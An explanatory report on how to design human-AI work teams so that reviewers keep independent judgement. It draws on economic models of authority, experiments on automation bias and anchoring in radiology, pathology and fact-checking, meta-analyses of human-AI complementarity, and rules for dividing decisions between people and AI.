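# Designing human-AI work teams so that people keep independent judgement

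## What a human-AI work team is and why independent judgement matters

A human-AI work team is a group of people and AI systems that share work on a task. Examples include a loan officer working with a credit-scoring model, a radiologist with a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a software engineer with an AI system that writes code. Researchers usually define such teams more strictly. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) quotes a recent definition under which the AI is at least partly autonomous, acts as a team member, has abilities that complement those of the people, and works interdependently with them toward a common goal. The paper objects that such wording hardly helps to distinguish an AI teammate from an AI tool. It is easier to start from a decision the team has to make and ask who holds which rights over it.

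### The rights inside one decision

Decision rights are the rules on who may propose, decide, approve, overrule and audit a given kind of decision. On GitHub, for example, a platform where programmers store and review code, a programmer submits a proposed change as a "pull request", and somebody else normally reads it before it enters the shared code. Someone first has to frame the question by settling which problem the change should solve, and someone proposes an answer by writing the change. A reviewer decides whether the change is sound, and a person with the power to put it into effect approves it. A senior maintainer may overrule them both. Months later, somebody may audit the accepted changes to see which ones caused faults. A loan goes through similar stages, from the bank's choice of what an application must show to the later check on who repaid.

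Economists divided decisions into steps in this way long before AI. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) distinguished initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding decision-makers' performance). The same party usually initiates and implements. They argued that when that party does not bear the main financial consequences, organisations survive by giving ratification and monitoring to someone else. They thought small organisations, where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, could efficiently leave all four steps to those people, provided they also carry the risk. An AI system loses nothing when a loan goes bad, so the case for a separate check on it is fairly strong.

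The rights can change quickly, as GitHub's rules for its AI system Copilot show. When someone asks Copilot to write a change in a project that requires approvals, that person's approval does not count, so another reviewer must approve the change (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*). In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. Days later, GitHub added an option, off by default, for Copilot to submit approvals that count toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A project that requires only one approval can now give an AI system the right to approve by changing a setting.

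Job titles tend to hide these differences. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) treats authority as specific to each action. For example, an AI "critic" in a research team may find a flaw in an experiment but have no authority to stop it.

### Common arrangements and their vocabulary

In an AI-as-advisor arrangement, the AI makes a recommendation and one person makes the final decision. In an AI-first workflow, a loan officer sees the AI's output together with the application, before forming a view. In a judge-first workflow, the officer records a provisional decision, then sees the AI's output and may revise the decision.

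Other arrangements change who decides. Under selective automation, the AI decides the applications it is confident about, and people decide the rest. In a hybrid confirmation tree, an officer and the AI judge separately, and a second officer decides when they disagree. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps with tools, so the people working with it supervise a course of action, not just one answer.

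Independent judgement is a view formed from the evidence of the case without having seen the AI's answer. People must form such a view in the judge-first workflow and the hybrid confirmation tree, but cannot in an AI-first workflow, where they see the AI's answer first. Automation bias and anchoring both work against careful judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of any, without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer seen or given to influence the final one. Designers sometimes add a cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface that makes the user think before accepting AI output.

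An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation or stops its action. Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. A team achieves complementarity when it performs better than either the person or the AI alone.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A loan officer who signs every grade an AI model proposes has formal authority but no real authority.

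Their model has a boss and a subordinate choosing among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her favourite, which brings her *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which brings her *αB* on average, where *α* (between 0 and 1) measures how far their interests coincide. With *g(E)* as her cost of investigating, the boss can expect

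*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g(E)*.

An uninformed boss rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal because an alternative picked blindly could be worse. She therefore has real authority only in the share of cases she is informed about, *E*. The subordinate has it in a share (1 − *E*)·*e*, where *e* is the share of cases the subordinate is informed about. If an AI takes the subordinate's place with a proposal ready for every case, and the reviewer looks into 30 of every 100 cases, the AI has real authority over the other 70, regardless of who has formal authority.

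If the boss has not looked, it is reasonable for her to sign. She also chooses how hard to look, and investigates until the marginal cost reaches (1 − *αe*)·*B*, which shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and more trustworthy. Overload raises her marginal cost, so it also leads her to investigate less. Aghion and Tirole set one benefit against the loss of control: a subordinate who expects less interference puts in more effort. An AI system does not need this encouragement, so the benefit largely disappears.

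In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted the model to a team in which an AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *E* at no extra cost, while a human must work to find anything. In a simple version, human effort equals 1 − *E* when the AI has the final say and 1 − *βE* when the human has it, where *β* is the share of the human's possible benefit that the AI's choice delivers. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and the AI improves from 0.6 to 0.9. Human effort falls from 0.4 to 0.1 under AI authority, and from 0.7 to 0.55 under human authority. Giving the person the final say therefore makes the decline smaller but doesn't prevent it. Athey and colleagues also find conditions under which an organisation does better with a less reliable AI. These results are theoretical and cover only incentives, not the psychological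 pressures to conform.

In code review, a record of approval can be a poor guide to who has real authority. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 283 changes written by AI agents in the repository of the software project crewAI. On 220 of them, the maintainer's account had posted a comment saying that a crew of AI agents made the review, and on 162 this was the only comment from a third party. Counting comments by account would have credited a person with all 220. Across a wider set of projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agent-written changes with a recorded review, AI agents alone had reviewed 57.6%, people and agents together 34.3%, and people alone 8.1%. These shares may understate human attention, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace.

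*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, found that the median project merges almost nothing without review, and that the share of agents' changes merged without review has been falling. Projects that skip reviews do so more often for agent-written tests (69%) than for agent-written bug fixes (25%), which seems a sensible way to account for risk.

A review rate doesn't measure how much the reviewer could do. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and has real power to override or escalate the decision. Otherwise approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may have to answer for outcomes they can't control. They add that whoever selects the approver's options can shape the decision without having any right to approve it.

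### What independence is worth in numbers

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 100 cases and gets 15 wrong. A person judging alone is right in 80% of cases. If the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the person is also right in 80% of the 15 cases the AI gets wrong, and so catches 12 of its errors. If the person instead accepts the AI's answer unchecked in 70% of cases, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, they check only 4.5 of the 15 errors on average and catch 3.6. They catch over two thirds fewer errors, even though their skill hasn't changed.

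| Per 100 cases | Person judges every case alone | Person adopts 70% unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught | 12 | 3.6 |
| AI errors missed | 3 | 11.4 |
| Correct AI answers disputed | 17 | 5.1 |
| Cases in which person and AI agree | 71 | 91.3 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The lower rows show that when the person judges alone, only 4.2% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with 15% of the AI's answers overall. When the person mostly copies, agreement rises to 91 cases in 100, but the error rate among the agreed answers is only slightly lower than the AI's own. A manager who watches only the agreement rate would therefore prefer the worse arrangement. Agreement is weak evidence of quality unless one knows that the reviewer reached the answer separately.

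The team also has to correct the errors that the person catches. The independent person disputes 29 of the AI's answers, 17 of which are correct. If the team always adopted the person's answer, it would be right in 80 cases, fewer than the 85 the AI gets right alone. If it settled all 29 disputes correctly, it would be right in 97. Independent judgement identifies cases that deserve a second look, and the gain depends on how the team resolves them.

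These figures assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, which is often untrue. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. If the person were right in only half of the 15 cases the AI gets wrong, because unclear scans mislead both, they would catch 7.5 errors even if they never copied the AI. A person who is strong where the AI is weak would catch more than 12.

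People do not seem to allow for this overlap. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, a management scholar at Purdue University, describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an image-classifying AI. The radiologists treated the AI's assessment as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate.

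### How combinations perform on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference on complementarity, is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. It covers 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in it are now outdated. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI combinations performed better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

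The results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose among fixed options, combinations fell 0.27 short of the better party. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they exceeded it by 0.19. The gain for creation tasks is estimated from 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

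Whether the human or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Combinations outperformed the human alone by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the result mostly applies to AI used as an advisor. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to people and AI in advance, too few to settle whether that works better.

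Later papers have qualified this finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only the studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most experiments lacked features that would help people learn when to rely on the AI, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Studies with such feedback had better results, though this evidence is tentative.

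The same team's follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Human-AI combinations beat the human alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two working alone (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall is larger than in the earlier meta-analysis, but the two intervals overlap, so it does not establish that combinations have got worse. It is still hard to argue from these results that generative AI has solved the problem. Combinations that divided the work between human and AI did better on both comparisons, a pattern that was only a conjecture in the 2024 paper.

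Several things weaken the newer result. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better party rests on 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, and leaving out the outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20. The analysis of what helps is exploratory and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models it covers are presumably well behind those in use in late 2026.

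Neither average shows why a team fell short, because reviewers who accept wrong answers and reviewers who reject right ones can produce the same negative number. The radiologists in Moehring's account gave the AI too little weight, although it outperformed about three quarters of them. In a separate experiment he described, fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and they did worse than the AI would have done alone on the cases where it was very confident.

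## Why people reviewing AI output stop judging for themselves

A reviewer who approves a wrong answer may have looked at too little of the evidence, adjusted the AI's figure too little, decided that checking wasn't worth the time, or mistaken a fluent explanation for their own reasoning. All four look the same in a log of decisions, and most experiments capture more than one of them at once. The distinction matters for design because a bonus for accuracy may persuade someone to check but does little for a person who believes they already have.

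### Looking at less of the evidence

Radiology has the most direct evidence on search, since cameras can record where on a scan a reader looks. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms alone, then six weeks later read the same 60 with a commercial program that marked and scored suspicious regions. The team had picked cases on which the program often failed. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked regions on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

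On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they read with AI six weeks later. That is a fall from 10 of the 14 cancers to between five and six.

The readers' eyes also paused less often on these images, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the team attributing the missed lesions to reduced search effort. That probably explains some of the misses, but the readers' eyes paused only about 6% less often, whereas detection almost halved. Some readers may well have looked at the right spot and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it.

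All the readers in the study did the round with AI second, so they may have detected fewer cancers because they had become more reluctant to recall women for further tests. But the team found that viewing behaviour changed only where the AI was wrong, which a general reluctance to recall wouldn't explain. They also caution that they tested one vendor's program, on readers with little experience of using AI. Because they chose how often the program failed, the result indicates how badly a miss by the AI can affect readers, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

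In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a team led by Jessie Gommers at Radboud University Medical Center had radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were better at telling which women had cancer when they used AI. They also spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. A narrower search can therefore raise average performance as long as the AI mostly flags the right areas, but it makes radiologists more likely to miss cancers the AI doesn't flag.

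### Why silence can be riskier than a false alarm

When the program wrongly marked healthy women, the median specificity of readers in the study by Taib and colleagues (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. They still recalled most of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the program placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. A low score may reassure readers even when the mark is a mistake.

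When the program raises a false alarm, the reader can examine the marked spot and see the evidence for rejecting it. If the program wrongly marks nothing, the reader can discover the mistake only by searching the whole image, which the program seemed to have done already.

When an AI program marks nothing on a scan, it is also nearly always right. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, supposes that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer. If a program checked scans from 10,000 such women, missed a fifth of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked a tenth of the healthy women, it would leave 8,972 scans unmarked. Eight of those, about one in 1,100, would show a cancer. A reader could clear unmarked scans for a long time without finding a reason to doubt the program. Wolfe adds that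 readers miss a larger share of cancers as the disease becomes rarer.

The two errors also have different consequences. If the clinic recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually settle the matter. If the program and the reader both miss a cancer, nobody may look again until the woman's next screening, unless a second reader catches it. The researchers advise against changes that add marks, an obvious response to such misses. Readers took a median of 34 seconds over scans with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over scans with none.

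### Starting from the AI's answer

Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who looks at everything. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. The experts judged 20 images without AI and, two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In both rounds, they judged half of the images against a 10-second countdown.

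The researchers modelled the final estimate as a weighted mix:

*final estimate* = *b₀* + *b₁* · *own earlier estimate* + *b₂* · *AI estimate*.

Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 on the expert's own estimate and 0.41 on the AI's. With it, they were 0.50 and 0.48. A 10-point increase in the AI's figure for an image would therefore raise the predicted final estimate by 4.1 points without time pressure and 4.8 points with it. A separate measure of reliance, running from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), rose significantly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

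It is debatable how much of this is bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is rational, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. No group repeated the task without AI, so the AI may not have caused all of the apparent pull. A second unaided estimate would also land near the AI's figure whenever both were close to the truth. The pull persisted, though more weakly, when the AI was inaccurate, which is better evidence of anchoring.

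The harm is easier to see at a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, which one common form of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, correct AI advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but it moved slightly more of them to the wrong side of the cutoff than to the correct side. Experts followed the AI to the wrong side 19 times with time pressure and 19 times without it, but their average error in these cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4). With so few cases, this difference in error is only suggestive.

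More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found the same pattern with much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists saw what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

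### Saving effort when the AI is usually right

A reviewer can also skip the check on purpose. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss investigates less as the subordinate becomes better informed, and the same reasoning applies to anyone who approves AI output. Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of the errors. If the AI is wrong in one case in 20, the reviewer spends an average of 125 minutes checking for each error found. If it is wrong in one case in 100, the average rises to 625 minutes, more than ten hours. At some point it becomes reasonable to stop checking, at least for a reviewer who does not suffer the consequences of the errors that get through.

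Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how people respond when disagreeing with an AI takes extra work. They had 2,784 online participants review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Some participants only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The participants were avoiding work, whatever the AI's track record, so the study is better evidence that people defer to save effort than that they defer because the AI is usually right.

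In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, then a researcher at Harvard Business School, developed a model in which people try less hard as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, for which he had scores from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone, while others received AI recommendations that were right either about 75% or about 85% of the time.

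Popular accounts overstate the results. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with the better AI became lazy and made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI or none. Collins calculated from the working paper that recruiters decided correctly in 72.3% of cases alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The three groups were therefore close in accuracy, and those with the better AI did no worse than those with none. The weaker AI had a statistically significant advantage only on a measure that used the recruiters' confidence ratings, and that result barely passed the usual threshold.

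Collins also points out that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI. One group read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that it had performed "well" and made "some", so the effect may come from the praise rather than the stated accuracy. He is more optimistic that the findings on time and effort would replicate. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put in less work when they think the AI is good, but weak evidence that a better AI produces worse hiring decisions.

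### Taking the AI's reasoning for one's own

Chatbots give reasons along with their answers, and following a fluent argument can feel much like having made it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with using a tool strategically, as people use a calculator, while still reasoning for themselves. They treat AI as a "System 3" alongside what psychologists call System 1 (fast, intuitive thinking) and System 2 (slow, deliberate thinking).

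They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments, collecting 9,593 answers from 1,372 participants. Everyone solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants given AI could consult a chatbot as much or as little as they liked. It ran on GPT-4o, a model now well out of date. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short rationale each time.

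In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. Those with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. These scores include puzzles on which people with AI didn't consult the chatbot, so they probably understate its effect when they did.

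Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. On one puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when it was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct AI reduces the effect of time pressure, but that conclusion relies on data from people who chose to use the chatbot often. In their pooled analysis of all the experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and with a correct AI.

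Some of the 450 people in the third experiment received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice in 42.3% of cases, compared with 20.0% without the payment and feedback, and they followed correct advice slightly more often. This is encouraging because they became more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the feedback.

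| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved every score, but people still did far worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. The gap was, if anything, wider with pay and feedback (18.7 points) than without them (11.7 points), although the figures without AI in this experiment come from only one puzzle per person.

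These numbers may not carry over to work. The tasks were short puzzles, and the chatbot was wrong half the time, which makes it far worse than anything a sensible organisation would deploy. Shaw and Nave classify as surrender 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot when it was wrong. But its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of themselves, so some of those people would have made the same mistake alone. The comparison with people who had no AI avoids this problem and gives a more modest loss of 14 points.

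It is harder to establish whether participants mistook the chatbot's reasoning for their own. The experiments measured people's answers and confidence, and higher confidence could simply reflect trust in a tool that usually deserves it. In the first two experiments, people received no feedback that would have shown them this trust was misplaced. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that the theory faces significant challenges as currently framed, and defend a rival account. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language strengthens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

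*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that some radiology residents kept their classification of a scan after seeing the AI's output and changed only how confident they were in it. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgement, so they may have become surer without seeing anything new in the image. Of the four causes, this one has the least evidence so far.

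### Clinging to one's own view against better advice

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct recommendations. Those with the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right 74.4% of the time, so in every 100 cases they must have rejected at least 10 correct recommendations, and more if they also rejected some wrong ones. Collins concludes that for a simple prediction task like this one, the firm would do better to remove the recruiters than to make them more attentive.

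The pathology experts, too, seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. This is probably partly because they were overconfident in their own reading of the case, like the radiologists in Moehring's experiment. Bad experiences also matter. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than people overall.

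People may hold an AI to a different standard than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

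In the emissions task, participants who were sceptical of AI found more of its errors and were more accurate overall than those who favoured automation. But the researchers had planted errors for them to find. If the AI had been nearly always right, the same scepticism could easily have led them to reject correct answers, as the recruiters did.

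## Which decisions the AI takes, which people take, and which they share

People follow wrong advice and reject right advice when they have to reconcile their own answer with an AI's. An organisation can reduce these errors by dividing decisions between people and the AI in advance. A bank could divide them by type, so that the AI approves small card limits and people handle business loans. It could also divide them by case, so that the AI decides the applications it can classify with high confidence, or by stage, so that the AI collects an applicant's records and a loan officer judges them.

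### Dividing by type of decision

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, sorts decisions by ambiguity (how unclear the data leave the answer) and risk (how much damage a wrong decision does, and how hard it is to reverse). The briefing splits each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting means gathering information, weighing options, and authorising and carrying out a choice. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and improving the system.

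| Kind of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Company sets the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Company sets its risk tolerance and guardrails | AI, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A person who owns the risk |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor | People, using AI |
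| Strategic | High | High | Executives | People, with AI support | Executives |

One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, had more than 50 AI agents in operation in early 2026. One agent helps with the routine decision of which customers to target in a marketing campaign. It turns marketers' requests into database queries, which has cut the time needed by 60%. Marketing teams still review the customer lists before a campaign starts, though they may give the agent more freedom as they gain confidence in it.

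An agent's decision to upgrade a customer's plan is consequential, because the rules are clear but a mistake is costly. The company's leaders ruled that it must never get a customer's price wrong, and they used that rule to decide which interactions agents could handle alone. Agents start with small groups of customers. Generating ideas for marketing campaigns is exploratory, because staff can discard a bad idea before it does any harm. Balancing demand and capacity in the phone network is strategic. Fifteen agents analyse network data and others combine their findings, but people decide, because the choice means trading off reliability, cost and customers' experience.

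The matrix is a sensible list of questions to ask before deploying an AI. But it is based on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and MIT CISR reports no test of whether companies that use the matrix make better decisions. The results from One New Zealand are about speed and volume. For example, agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app.

Neither scale accounts for whether people or the AI are better at the decision, which mattered more than the type of task in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The advice on consequential decisions would also leave people monitoring an AI that is presumably right nearly all the time, so they would have little reason to keep checking.

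Decisions can also move from one box of the matrix to another. One New Zealand's marketing teams are now building agents that run whole campaigns, which MIT CISR treats as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. The company has also automated more of its network control, although people should lead those decisions under the matrix. A company would therefore have to reclassify its decisions as its agents gain powers.

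### Dividing case by case

Decisions of the same type can vary in difficulty. Most loan applications may be easy, while a few are close calls. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a rule for dividing such cases and tested it in the fact-checking experiment that Moehring described.

The rule compares two numbers. The AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. This assessment is calibrated, which means that 70% of the statements with a score of 0.7 really are true. An AI deciding alone would call a statement true whenever *x* is above one half, so it would be right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. The other number, *V(x)*, is the probability that a person who sees *x* decides correctly. The AI should decide a case when

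max{*x*, 1 − *x*} > *V(x)*,

and a person should decide it otherwise.

If the AI gives a statement a score of 0.24, it would call the statement false and be right 76% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people who see this score are right 73% of the time, so the AI should decide. If the score is 0.5, the AI would be right only 50% of the time, while people are right 62% of the time, so a person should decide.

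Someone who used the AI's score perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. *V(x)* would then never fall below max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, and the rule would give every case to people. The only accuracy-based reason to automate a case is therefore that people use the score badly.

To estimate *V(x)*, an organisation needs records of the decisions people made when shown the score, and of which decisions were correct. It can then predict how accurate other arrangements would be without trying each one. The prediction assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the kinds of cases they receive.

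### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two thirds of which were true. They saw GPT-4o's assessment and could search the web themselves, while GPT-4o had no internet access. Each correct answer earned them 35 cents, and accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20.

The participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. But they did worse than the AI when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. The researchers used these results to design five policies. In September 2024 they tested the policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under every policy.

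| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its score on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people judge the rest without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see only a low, middle or high score | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

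Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its score on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The score carried little information about those statements, so it couldn't help much. People could therefore judge them independently with almost no loss of accuracy, knowing only that 57% of the statements they received were true. When people had to decide every case, by contrast, hiding the score lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%.

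Selective automation also reduced the average time people spent per statement, from 45 seconds when they decided everything with the score to 16 seconds when they judged only the uncertain cases without the score. The 16-second average includes the statements the AI decided. But nobody formed a view on those statements, so nobody could notice when the AI was confidently wrong.

This arrangement can also make people look worse than they are. The estimates imply that people get only about 64% of the uncertain statements right, because those statements are harder. A manager who compared this figure with the AI's accuracy on the easy statements might wrongly conclude that the people were the weak part of the team and remove them.

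The predictions were close, except that people without AI did better than expected, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. This violates the assumption that only the displayed probability matters, though the effect was small.

The researchers also calculated how well a statistical model could do with both the AI's scores and the participants' own probability estimates. It reached 75.3%, barely more than selective automation. Combining people's estimates with the AI's would have helped little here, though it might help more on tasks where people have more information that the AI lacks.

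### Two ways of misusing the same score

Participants did worse than a confident AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Statements they called definitely false were true 29% of the time, and those they called definitely true were false 16% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues separated this overconfidence from a tendency to neglect the AI. In a simple version of their analysis, a person's final probability *p* depends on the AI's score *x* and on *s*, the probability that the person's own evidence supports:

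log-odds(*p*) = *b* · log-odds(*x*) + *c* · log-odds(*s*).

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If the two sources are independent and a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the correct weights are *b* = 1 and *c* = 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. The radiologists in Moehring's other experiment gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.87.

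In an invented case, the AI's score is 0.8 but the person's own evidence supports only 0.3. With the correct weights, the probability that the statement is true is 63%. The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' 41%, so both groups would wrongly lean towards "false". But the fact-checkers would need to learn how unreliable their own evidence is, and the radiologists how reliable the AI is.

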